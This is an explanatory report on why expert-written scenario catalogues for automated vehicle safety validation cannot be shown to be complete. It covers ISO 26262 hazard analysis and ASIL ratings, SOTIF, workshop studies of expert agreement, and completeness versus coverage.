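# Why scenario catalogues for automated vehicle safety validation cannot be complete when written by experts alone

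## What is a scenario catalogue, and what does ISO 26262 ask of it?

A scenario catalogue is a list of driving situations that developers of an automated vehicle use to look for hazards, write safety requirements and plan tests. An entry can be as short as "a slower car pulls out ahead on the motorway". Engineers have usually written these lists from experience and discussion. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) argues that an expert-written catalogue may represent critical situations, but that nobody can guarantee it contains every possible combination, because the writing is "more creative than systematic". This matters because ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, requires developers to find hazards systematically.

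### Scenes, scenarios and their three forms

Much of the field uses definitions that Simon Ulbrich and colleagues published in 2015. A scene is a snapshot of one moment that includes the road and its surroundings, the road users, what each of them can see and do, and the relationships among all of these. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, beginning with an initial scene and connected by actions and events. Ulbrich's group cautioned that a description of a scene can be complete only in a simulated world, and that on a real road it is always some observer's partial view.

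The operational design domain (ODD) sets the outer limit of a catalogue. It is the set of conditions for which the developer designs the automated driving system, such as motorways in daylight at up to 130 km/h. In *Defining operating scenarios*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Hawkins tells developers to fix the ODD first, then write scenarios to cover it, and then check the coverage. He concedes that public roads present too many scenarios to specify exhaustively and in detail. He advises keeping scenarios simple enough to cover the ODD but detailed enough to include every feature on which a hazard depends.

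How much detail a scenario needs depends on who will use it. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three forms of scenario, shown here using a motorway cut-in with illustrative numbers.

A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words. For example, the automated vehicle drives in the left lane of a two-lane motorway, and a slower car in the right lane pulls out in front of it. People can read and debate such a description and think of variants. The words must come from an agreed vocabulary because experts from different fields describe the same manoeuvre in different terms and at different levels of detail.

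The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges:

- speed of the automated vehicle: 100 to 130 km/h
- speed of the other car: 80 to 120 km/h, and always lower than that of the automated vehicle
- gap when the other car crosses the lane marking: 5 to 60 m
- duration of the lane change: 2 to 6 s

Developers may specify a probability distribution for each parameter's range, or a correlation between two parameters. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) represents the space of a logical scenario with n parameters as V₁ × … × Vₙ, where each V is one parameter's range.

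The concrete scenario is a single point in that space: 120 km/h, 90 km/h, 20 m, 3 s. The vehicles close at 30 km/h, about 8.3 m/s, so they would collide after 2.4 seconds if neither changed speed. A simulator or test track can run a scenario only when it is specified at this level, and the scenario becomes a test case once someone adds pass/fail criteria.

Because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, and software can keep generating them by picking new values. But picking values cannot fill a gap at the functional level. If nobody wrote down a scenario in which a pedestrian walks along the carriageway, varying the speeds and distances in a cut-in scenario will not produce it.

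### From item definition to safety goal

ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. ISO published the first edition in 2011 and the second in 2018. The scope note in the second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the standard to hazards that arise when these systems malfunction and excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they do when everything works. A scenario catalogue is first used in the concept phase, which Part 3 covers and which comes before detailed hardware and software design.

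The developer begins with the item definition. An "item" is the system, or group of systems, that provides a function of the whole vehicle. In the running example, it is the motorway driving function, from sensors to brakes. The definition sets out what the function does, its boundaries, its operating environment, the law that applies and the other items it depends on. The developer derives the first operating scenarios from this description.

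The next step is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which begins with the situation analysis. According to Menzel and colleagues, developers must describe all the operational situations and operating modes in which a malfunction would result in a hazardous event, including situations of correct use and foreseeable misuse. "Operational situation" is the standard's term, which Menzel and colleagues would replace with "operational scenario".

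Then the team identifies hazards. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. The team must describe each hazard at the level of the vehicle, as a bystander could observe it, so it would write "the vehicle left its lane" rather than "the lane-detection software crashed". *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) lists six main hazards for an automated vehicle: acceleration, braking or a change of course that is either missing when the situation requires it or improper when it happens. When identifying hazards, the team assumes that every other sufficiently independent system works, and ignores safety mechanisms that it intends to add later.

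Whether a malfunction can injure someone depends on the driving situation. A failure to brake is harmless on an empty road but dangerous when a car pulls out 20 m ahead. The team rates each such dangerous combination of malfunction and situation, which is called a hazardous event. The catalogue supplies the driving situation for every hazardous event in the analysis.

The team rates each event on severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avert the harm). Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes of the 2011 edition, here in shortened form:

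| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no injuries | incredible | controllable in general |
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | severe injuries, survival probable | a few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more can |
| 3 | life-threatening or fatal injuries | once a month or more for an average driver | fewer than 90% can |
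| 4 | – | almost every drive | – |

An event in class 0 on any of the three needs no further rating. For the rest, the team reads the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from a second table:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
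| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Levels A to D carry increasingly strict rules for development. Each result in the table depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and any lower sum gives QM.

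Suppose the vehicle in the example has a driver assistance system that fails to brake for the cut-in, and an attentive driver is at the wheel. A collision at motorway speed can kill, so severity is S3. Cars pull out on almost every motorway trip, so exposure is E4. If the team judges that at least 90% but fewer than 99% of drivers would brake or steer in time, controllability is C2. The three ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

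The wording of the catalogue entry affects this result. Suppose someone had written "a slower motorcycle pulls out at night, in heavy rain, inside roadworks". Most drivers meet that a few times a year at most, so exposure falls to E2, the sum to 7 and the rating to ASIL A, although the malfunction is the same. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) warn in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* that finely divided scenes are individually improbable, and that their low exposure lowers the ASIL. For that reason they limited most features of their own scenes to two values, such as "valid" or "invalid" weather. Lengthening a catalogue by dividing common situations too finely can therefore make it worse.

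The rating also affects development costs. For example, the standard highly recommends that developers test the finished code back to back against the model it came from for ASIL C and D, but only recommends it for A and B. Khastgir and colleagues observe that such costs push the industry towards lower ratings. To test how far experts agree, they asked twelve practitioners, eight of whom described themselves as functional safety specialists, to rate the same two hazardous events for a slow driverless pod in three groups. For the pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist, the groups chose ASIL A, B and C. After the organisers shuffled the members, two groups chose C and the third chose QM. Even with written rules for severity and controllability, the groups at first gave three different answers for each event, and after another shuffle they agreed only on the second event, unintended braking.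 Twelve people are a small sample, but they rate hazards professionally, and they were given the events, so the exercise did not test whether they could find them.

HARA ends with safety goals. The developer formulates one for each hazardous event not rated QM, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes, and derives every later safety requirement from these goals. In the example, the goal might read "the vehicle shall brake in time for a vehicle entering its lane", with the ASIL attached. A situation that nobody listed gets no rating and leads to no goal of its own. The omission does no damage when a listed situation has already produced the same goal at the same or a higher ASIL, but it is a concern when none has.

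### The wording of the requirement

Both papers by Bagschik and his co-authors quote the 2011 edition's requirement that hazardous events "shall be determined systematically by using adequate techniques". ISO suggested five techniques: brainstorming, checklists, quality history (the record of faults in earlier products), field studies, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team considers how each part or function of a system could fail and what would follow.

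Bagschik and colleagues found little they could use in this list when they applied it to an unmanned vehicle that shields road workers on the hard shoulder. They did not consider unstructured brainstorming and checklists a legitimate way to cover all the relevant situations. The vehicle was to be the first of its type, so it had no quality history or field studies. Classical FMEA needs a detailed design, which does not yet exist in the concept phase. Another version of FMEA works from functions alone, but the team must still create a representative set of scenes in which to study the effects.

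ISO changed the passage in 2018. According to Graubohm and colleagues, developers must now determine hazards systematically from the item's possible malfunctioning behaviour, and the suggested methods are FMEA and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, a team takes an element, a parameter and a guide word, such as "valve", "flow" and "too much", and asks what would happen. Clause 6.4.2.2 of the new edition still lists brainstorming, checklists, quality history and field studies as support for the two structured methods.

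This tightens the standard, but only for half of the problem. FMEA and HAZOP help a team list what the vehicle might do wrong, but they don't generate the traffic situations in which it might do so, so the team relies on what its members know. Hawkins found no clear guidance on how to define operating scenarios in either the 2011 edition or the first version of the companion standard, ISO 21448.

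The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current until a third edition, now in preparation, replaces it. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026, and gives the same date for the draft of Part 10, the explanatory part. The new edition will probably be published in the last quarter of 2027, according to *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA. Part 3 is to be renamed "Product development at the item level", the title given to its working draft in *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN.

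### When no driver is there to step in

ISO 26262 could assume a human driver. The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and at Levels 1 and 2 a person supervises the system throughout. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over on request. From Level 4 the system must manage without human help within its operational design domain (ODD).

Removing the driver enlarges the catalogue. A lane-keeping assistant does not have to handle a police officer waving traffic onto the hard shoulder, because the driver does. Without a driver, the developer must analyse that situation and every other one the driver used to handle. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer regard the number of scenarios as a main difference between Levels 1–2 and Levels 3–4. When the Braunschweig team followed the instructions of ISO 26262 closely, it identified more than 21,000 potentially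 hazardous scenarios even for the hard-shoulder vehicle, which does little more than follow a lorry at a set distance. Graubohm and colleagues cite this figure as a warning.

The ratings also change. Controllability is mostly an estimate of what drivers can do, and Khastgir and colleagues point out that the argument changes once the driver is no longer a fallback. Controllability then depends on what passengers and other road users can do. The pod in their workshop had an emergency stop button and no pedals. In the motorway example, the person in the car pulling out might see the danger and speed up, but few teams would count on 90% of people doing so. Controllability therefore becomes C3, and the failure to brake moves from ASIL C to ASIL D. Exposure also fits less well, because its classes refer to how often one driver meets a situation. A situation that each car meets once a year will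 happen nearly three times a day across a fleet of a thousand cars.

Showing that an automated vehicle is safe by test driving alone, without a scenario catalogue, would take an impractical amount of driving. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner calculated in 2016 how far such a vehicle would have to drive in field tests before release. If fatal accidents occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, that chance must be 5% or less, so d must be at least 3/λ. The test fleet must therefore drive three times the average distance between fatal accidents without having one. If that average is 500 million km, to use a round figure, the fleet must drive 1.5 billion km, which would take a hundred cars 150 years at 100,000 km a year each. One fatal accident during testing raises the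 factor from 3 to about 4.7, and a substantial software change arguably means restarting the distance count from zero.

Menzel and colleagues call distance-based validation economically unacceptable at higher levels of automation, and Neurohr and colleagues consider it infeasible from Level 3. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer report that Wachenfeld and Winner propose testing by scenario instead and moving much of the testing into simulation. This avoids a great deal of driving, because most kilometres are uneventful and a simulator can skip them. But random driving brings up situations that nobody thought of, at roughly the rate they occur on the road, whereas a scenario-based test contains only what a person or procedure put into it.

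### Harm without a fault

An automated vehicle can also cause a crash when nothing has malfunctioned. The car that pulls out may be towing a low, empty trailer that the camera software, though working as built, does not recognise as an obstacle. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise from limits of performance and from foreseeable misuse. Graubohm and colleagues note that a team which analyses functional safety alone will find neither kind. The SOTIF method resembles HARA, except that the team looks for triggering conditions within a scenario, such as the trailer, instead of malfunctions.

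ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous for the system and whether its developers know about them. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, such as a cut-in with a wide gap that the vehicle has handled in every test. Area 2 contains known hazardous scenarios, such as the trailer once an engineer has noticed the problem. Area 3 contains hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. Nobody can give an example of one, because writing it down would move it to area 2. Area 4 contains unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. Developers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its ODD, and area 3 by searching for the scenarios in it, until the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they set beforehand.

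Every entry in a scenario catalogue belongs to area 1 or 2, because a listed scenario is a known one. The scenarios the experts left out belong to area 3 or 4, and no one can tell from the catalogue alone how many there are or which area each belongs to. New scenarios can also enter area 3 after the catalogue is finished. Neurohr and colleagues give the examples of new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and human drivers who change their habits once they share the road with automated vehicles.

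## How do experts write a catalogue, and why is the work called creative rather than systematic?

A scenario catalogue usually begins with a few engineers who know the vehicle, its sensors and its roads. They take the item definition, suppose that something has failed, and discuss where that failure could hurt someone. Frese, Hatebur and Aryus (2012) call this exercise a "thought experiment" in *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems*. Frese worked at Ford in Cologne, and the paper describes first-hand how engineers in the industry organise the exercise.

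### Workshops, guide words and matrices

In plain brainstorming, people call out situations and someone writes them down. Frese and his co-authors structure the search for failures. Before the meeting, the team prepares guide words such as "no", "unintended", "late" and "intermittent", and works out what each would mean for each main function. For example, for an electrical steering column lock, which stops a thief from steering a parked car, "unintended" means that the column locks while the driver needs to steer. They advise against splitting the functions too finely, because someone has to review the result.

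The team then looks for the driving situations, operating modes and environmental conditions in which each failure could cause harm. As a checklist, the team uses a database of situations from earlier projects. Engineers add new situations to the database as they find them, so that later teams overlook fewer.

*A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems* (Beckers, Holling and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of a version of this method with eight master's students in Munich, who had each worked in the car industry for one to four years. They analysed a steering lock with two functions, locking and unlocking. The students applied four guide words to each function, giving eight possible faults. The organisers supplied six driving situations: high speed, low speed, a parking manoeuvre, standstill with the engine on, standstill with the engine off, and towing.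 Crossing faults with situations gives a matrix of 48 cells. Unintended locking at high speed leaves the driver unable to steer, but at standstill with the engine off it does no harm. A student who ruled out a fault or a situation had to write down why, or point to another entry that covered it.

Such a matrix is systematic within its headings, because anyone can check that the team considered every cell. But people chose the headings, and that choice can't be checked in the same way. For example, a car coasting downhill with its engine off is moving, unpowered and not under tow. A student might file it under "low speed" and never consider what the dead engine changes.

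The students' precision, meaning the share of their entries that were correct, improved significantly when they discussed their results in groups, which is a good reason to hold workshops. But precision does not measure omissions, so a student who found three real hazards and missed ten would score 100%. Beckers and his co-authors also counted how many relevant fields each student filled in, but the fields came from their own template.

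### Where the situations come from

Teams seldom start from nothing. *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) names several existing lists that can be used to evaluate an automated vehicle, including the crash types in the US database of fatal accidents (FARS), the three-digit accident types that German insurers use, and collections of pre-crash scenarios, which describe the moments before a collision. These lists are valuable because every entry comes from real accidents, but those accidents happened to human drivers. An automated vehicle can fail where drivers cope without thinking, for example when its camera software does not recognise an empty trailer. Khastgir and colleagues add that accident investigations cover only past events and never reveal all the ways a system can fail.

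In 2021 a group of software researchers asked practitioners where their test scenarios came from. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, received these answers, with several allowed per person:

| Source of test scenarios | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| common real-world driving scenes | 80% |
| driving experience | 57% |
| public benchmarks | 54% |
| traffic laws and regulations | 40% |
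| accident reports | 23% |

The two most common answers both rely on what people have seen on the road. The scenarios were mostly everyday ones. On closed test tracks, 76% of respondents had tested lane changes and 72% had tested following another car, while 28% had tested emergency braking and 21% had tested collisions. Danger explains part of that gap, since more respondents tested collisions in simulation. One engineer told the researchers that his team had not expected low sun to hide the lane markings until it happened on a Californian highway.

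The figures give a rough picture of practice at the time. Of the 1,978 surveys sent out, 100 came back complete. Of those who replied, 54% worked in research institutes and only 7% for traditional carmakers.

Interviews in Sweden a year later, reported in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023), gave a similar impression. The 13 interviewees came from seven companies, and engineers there still selected most test scenarios by hand. At one large manufacturer, test engineers studied the system and chose the scenarios. Another had begun to invite developers as well, because they know the design better. The study also describes two rules of thumb that are both sensible but lead to different catalogues. One interviewee first defined the ODD and then wrote scenarios along its edges. A sensor specialist picked the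 worst case for detection range and assumed that anything milder would be safe.

Research on scenario generation has paid more attention to software than to this manual work. The survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) lists human experts as one of six ways to obtain scenarios. Experts may, for instance, draw a scenario as pictures or build it directly in a simulator. The survey mentions this approach briefly and excludes it from its scope.

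### The argument of 2017

Bagschik and colleagues argue that developers can determine hazardous events systematically, as ISO 26262 requires, only if they also find the driving situations systematically. They doubt that expert-written catalogues cover all combinations.

A team of experts may know every element of a scenario but not have time to discuss every combination. Ten road layouts, five kinds of weather and twenty manoeuvres form 1,000 combinations, and discussing each for five minutes would take about 83 hours. Adding four light conditions raises this to 4,000 combinations and about 333 hours. The team therefore picks some combinations, and it tends to pick the ones that come to mind.

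Since simulation saves driving but not this work, Bagschik's group concludes that developers would need more experts, or more of the experts' time.

The three researchers accept expert knowledge as a reasonable way to investigate a new item. They object only to the process by which experts create scenarios, which they call "more creative than systematic". They cite no experiment for this description, but it is fair, because nobody can say beforehand what a brainstorming session will produce or explain afterwards why it stopped where it did.

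For the unmanned hard-shoulder vehicle, the Braunschweig team had generated scenes by combining entries in a database, and many of the results were physically impossible or made no sense. The team handled these cases by adding exceptions to the combining step. For example, the vehicle could use certain operating modes only on the normal hard shoulder and others only at slip roads. That knowledge shaped the catalogue, but a reviewer would not have found it in the database. The team concluded that developers should state their assumptions explicitly, and proposed storing them in an ontology, a machine-readable model of road traffic and its rules.

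### Kemmann's diagnosis

Kemmann had made much the same complaint two years earlier in a doctoral thesis, *SAHARA* (2015). According to the thesis, engineers in the car industry use formal models and other structured methods to implement safety requirements, but they often work unsystematically when finding those requirements and rely largely on creativity techniques such as brainstorming. Kemmann considered methods for identifying single failures fairly mature and saw more of the trouble in the driving situations.

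Safety engineers mostly kept these situations as lists of short texts, which can be ambiguous. Kemmann gives the example of an entry containing the word "ice", which could mean that the weather is cold or that the road is slippery. Cold might matter to a battery, and a slippery road to the brakes, so an engineer who reuses the entry has to guess. A list also gives engineers little help in finding what is missing from it. If they add every new situation they come across, the list eventually becomes too long to use. That is a real objection to the growing database that Frese et al. recommend, although a short list that nobody updates would hardly be better.

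Contradictions are also easy to miss in text. A special case cannot occur more often than the general case that contains it, so "a motorcycle pulls out at night in rain" must not have a higher exposure class than "a vehicle pulls out". Nothing in a plain list alerts the team when they break this rule. According to Kemmann, manufacturers and suppliers settled exposure classes in laborious joint meetings, a method that worked only for very limited lists.

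Working by hand also limits the failures a team can consider. If a car has 100 functions and each can fail in one way, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of failures. Analysts therefore looked at one failure at a time, even though a car can lose power steering, headlights and engine torque together when a single power supply fails.

### What a systematic method requires

A systematic method first needs a stated rule for generating the entries, such as "cross every fault with every situation on this list". The instruction "think of dangerous situations" is not such a rule. With a stated rule, a reviewer can check whether the team followed it and can criticise the rule itself.

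Readers must also be able to trace the assumptions behind a catalogue. Glasmacher and colleagues find it difficult to judge whether expert collections are complete because the experts don't formally document their assumptions or reasoning. If a motorway catalogue has sixty scenarios and no tunnel, for example, readers can't tell whether the team left tunnels out because the vehicle will never enter one or simply forgot them. Written reasons for each exclusion, like those the Munich students gave, would show which it was.

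Bagschik's group asks for a consolidated vocabulary and a common understanding of how scenarios are organised. In the Swedish interviews, participants used the term "critical scenario" in different ways. Ten of the 13 used it for a situation that could cause harm. The sensor specialist used it for any situation in which a function fails, another engineer for very rare events, and two colleagues at one company for every relevant scenario. Mallya (2015) asked ISO 26262 experts from several parts of the world whether the driver belongs in the hazard analysis of an item, and found no consensus. This affects the catalogue because a team that includes the driver has reason to list situations involving distraction or confusion that another team would leave out.

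The method should also give the same result when someone repeats it. Khastgir's team adopts a definition of this by the risk researchers Aven and Heide, who separate three cases: a rerun of the same method gives the same result, two teams agree when they share methods and data, or two teams agree when they share only the scope and objectives. Two teams brainstorming from the same item definition are close to the last case, where agreement is hardest to achieve. A second team could check the work by examining it independently. Khastgir's team sees merit in that for hazard analysis but considers it impractical because of the time and staff it would take.

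### Four rounds with the same two events

Khastgir and his co-authors tested repeatability directly in their pod workshop, though for risk ratings rather than lists of situations. Nine of the twelve participants worked for vehicle manufacturers or their direct suppliers, two for suppliers further down the chain and one in research. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h.

Three groups of four had 25 minutes per round to rate both hazardous events, the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist and the unintended braking. The organisers reshuffled the groups after rounds 1 and 3 but kept each group's moderator. Before round 3, they handed out written rules for rating severity and controllability.

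| Round | Rules | Groups | ASIL, pod hits person | ASIL, unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | original | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | none | reshuffled | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | provided | as in round 2 | all different | all different |
| 4 | provided | reshuffled | still up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

The component ratings explain some of the disagreement between the groups. In round 2, all three groups gave the collision the highest severity, S3, so the difference between QM and ASIL C came entirely from exposure and controllability. The organisers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability.

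The rules based severity on the type of obstacle and the speeds involved. If the pod was travelling faster than 16 km/h, for example, hitting a nearly stationary pedestrian counted as S2, and hitting one moving at walking pace counted as S3. Controllability depended on braking strength, distance, time to collision and the pod's speed. To save time, the organisers had left out the type of collision and the slope of the road, and the participants made their own assumptions about both. Some rules were odd. For example, with strong braking, less than 6 m to the obstacle and under a second to impact, the pod counted as harder to control below 11 km/h than between 11 and 16 km/h. Once the groups had the rules, they disagreed more about controllability for both events.

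Even the agreement in round 4 is weaker than it looks. Two groups rated the severity of unintended braking S1 and the third rated it S2. Because the ASIL depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability classes, the third group must have chosen a lower class for exposure or controllability to reach ASIL A. By then, everyone had also discussed the same events three times with changing colleagues, and no control group had gone through all four rounds without the rules. The discussions may therefore have contributed as much to the agreement as the rules did.

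All three groups attributed their differences to the participants' perspectives. One mentioned training and experience. Another said that people from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently. Two groups thought the rules made the work more objective, while the third found the rules open to interpretation. Khastgir and his co-authors conclude that rules can make ratings more reliable if they are exhaustive or explained well enough, which is consistent with the results but only weakly supported by them.

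The workshop was small and tested only rating. Khastgir's team left hazard identification for later work, remarking that it "requires creativity", whereas rating allows a more structured framework. If specialists disagree this much when they are given the event and defined classes to choose from, they probably wouldn't agree more closely when identifying hazards from scratch.

### What experts are good at

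Bagschik and his co-authors say experts are good at identifying situations that are difficult to handle or unlikely to happen. An engineer who knows that a single camera judges distance poorly can go straight to the scenes that would expose this weakness, and one of the Swedish interviewees worked this way. If combinations were picked at random, most of the effort would go to scenes the camera handles well.

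Experts can also start before any data exist. The hard-shoulder vehicle had no predecessors, but engineers could still reason about what would happen if it drifted into the traffic beside it. Glasmacher's team notes that, in general, people can use argument to identify plausible situations that nobody has yet recorded. The team adds that developers need outside input for situations that nobody foresaw.

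Systematic methods also depend on expert knowledge. Bagschik's group takes much of its ontology from German road-building guidelines, but relies on experts for very unlikely objects and for places where real roads differ from the guidelines. Software can combine a loose horse with every road layout only if someone has thought to include a horse in the ontology.

The practitioners in Sweden valued expert knowledge but saw its limits. An engineer who worked on virtual testing called it a good foundation, especially early on, but said it "soon hits the ceiling on the coverage". Two others asked how many people a company could assign to the task. A business developer at a small consultancy pointed out that engineers do not know everything about real traffic and that their own experience affects how they see risk. Two interviewees found the approach especially useful for testing driver assistance,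 but the sensor specialist doubted it would work for highly automated driving, where many more hazardous events are possible.

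## What would it mean for a catalogue to be complete, and could anyone prove it?

Critics of expert-written catalogues often treat three separate claims as one: that such a catalogue is incomplete, that nobody could show it was complete even if it were, and that no catalogue of real traffic could ever be complete, whoever wrote it. Each claim needs its own support, and the third counts against systematic methods as much as against experts.

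### Incomplete, unprovable or impossible

One example is enough to show that a catalogue is incomplete, if it is a safety-relevant situation that can arise within the ODD and that no entry covers. For instance, a catalogue for public motorways is incomplete if it has no pedestrian on the carriageway. Such examples are not hard to find. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a methodological document from the French government's transport directorate, describes a September 2024 seminar at which participants thought up scenarios that went beyond the existing lists. But each example shows only that a particular list is incomplete, and it no longer does so once the missing entry is added.

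Nobody can show that a catalogue is complete if the team that wrote it stopped when it ran out of ideas or time, because stopping for either reason doesn't imply that no situation remains. This is true even if nobody has found a missing entry. A shopping list written from memory may contain everything the household needs, but the list itself is no evidence of that.

Bagschik and colleagues made this claim in 2017. They also doubt that experts find every combination, and so separately predict that the catalogues will be incomplete, but they do not back this prediction with a count of missing scenarios. Neurohr and colleagues agree about guarantees. They think systematic methods can control the gap between what experts identify and what is relevant, and explicit models can make it visible, but neither is certain to close it.

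In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, four Bosch engineers (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) argue that completeness is impossible. They describe public roads as an "open context", with infinitely many characteristics, interactions and effects that nobody can write down in full, and new ones appearing after a vehicle is on sale. They conclude that no complex system on such roads will ever be free of all risk.

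Infinite variety makes a complete catalogue impossible only if nobody can sort that variety into a finite number of entries without losing something relevant. For example, there are infinitely many possible gaps between two cars, yet the entries "under 20 m" and "20 m or more" cover them all.

If the only problem with expert-written catalogues is that experts follow no stated rule, then adopting one would at least partly solve it. If completeness is impossible because traffic can produce infinitely many scenarios, a catalogue generated by software will also be incomplete, so that argument counts against software too. Software might still miss fewer scenarios than experts do, but we would need evidence to show it.

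### Complete compared with what?

A catalogue can be complete relative to a model, a record of traffic, or the open world. We can prove completeness relative to a model and check it against a record of traffic.

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, show how this works for a model. They describe a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Suppose three features can vary: whether the automated vehicle turns or goes straight, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian crosses. With n independent yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ classes of scenario, so here there are eight. One recorded drive of the scene described covers one of the eight (12.5%), and software can list the other seven. When features depend on one another, as overtaking depends on having more than one lane, a tree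 of features rules out the impossible combinations.

Other tools do the same with logic. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) translates a model of possible scenarios into formulas and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true. Developers rerun the solver until it finds no new solutions, which gives them every scenario the model allows. This proves that the list is complete for that model, and expert discussion offers no comparable proof.

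The proof covers only what someone put into the model. None of the eight classes at the T-junction has a cyclist in it. Adding "cyclist present" as a fourth feature makes sixteen classes, and the coverage from the same recorded drive falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. The generator that Bagschik's group built in 2017 has a similar gap. It combines vehicles and manoeuvres in every way its rules allow, but it doesn't account for vehicle dimensions, so it never places two motorcycles beside one lorry.

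Developers can find omissions like these by checking whether every situation in hours of recorded driving fits an entry in the catalogue. If every situation fits, the catalogue is complete relative to that record, which may contain no snow, funeral processions or loose horses. How far statistics can extend this result to unrecorded traffic is a separate question.

Completeness relative to the open world would mean that the catalogue captures everything relevant that can happen within the ODD, recorded or not. This is the sense that matters to a pedestrian, but nobody can check it directly because there is no list of everything that can happen to compare the catalogue with. The French approach generates scenarios by combining descriptors of the road, the traffic and the conditions. DGITM concedes that such methods, though they produce great variety, do not let anyone verify that the designers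 included every reasonably foreseeable scenario.

### Complete categories, covered values

Glasmacher and colleagues distinguish completeness from coverage, two terms that engineers often use interchangeably. They define a "scenario concept" as a set of scenario categories with definitions, relations to one another and a stated purpose. A concept is sufficiently complete if it adequately captures every driving situation relevant to the use case, and it either meets that condition or does not. Coverage measures the extent to which a set of scenarios or parameter values represents a defined ODD or a predefined set of scenarios. A percentage can therefore describe a catalogue's coverage, such as 70% of the speeds observed in cut-ins, but not its completeness.

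The words "sufficiently", "relevant" and "adequately" require judgement, and people can disagree about a yes-or-no property as much as about a percentage. Glasmacher's team ties the judgement to the use case, which includes the ODD and the system under test. For example, a concept that leaves out the colour of cars can still be complete for a function that relies on radar, because radar cannot detect colour.

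A catalogue of concrete scenarios cannot be complete in this sense, because their parameters are continuous and no list can hold every value. If the motorway cut-in from the first section is described with speeds in whole kilometres per hour, gaps in whole metres and lane-change times in tenths of a second, there are about 2.4 million concrete scenarios, and none has a gap of 20.5 m. Neurohr's group warns that a safety violation can go undiscovered between the steps of any such division.

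The category "a slower car pulls out from the right-hand lane" includes the 20.5 m case and all the others, so a set of categories can be complete even though a list of exact values cannot. But a catalogue with the single entry "the vehicle meets another road user, or does not" would be complete for every road and still be useless to a test engineer. The broader a category is, the more its usefulness depends on whether its members really are alike.

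Coverage also cannot show whether a catalogue is complete, because it measures only the share of the catalogue's own classes that have been tested. A team that has tested all eight classes at the T-junction has 100% coverage, even though none of those classes includes a cyclist.

### Do infinitely many situations reduce to a finite list?

Defenders of finite catalogues reply that most differences between situations do not matter to the vehicle, so infinitely many situations fall into finitely many classes, and developers need only list the classes. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) aims for a finite catalogue of abstract scenarios, accompanied by an argument for its coverage.

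The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) bases its answer on physics. The association accepts that the combinations of natural phenomena and traffic are effectively infinite, and does not try to classify them all. Instead, it divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and asks what can disturb each. Perception relies on visible light, radio waves or infrared light, depending on the sensor. Decisions depend on the road's geometry and on other road users' positions and movements. Operation depends on the forces on the car's body and tyres.

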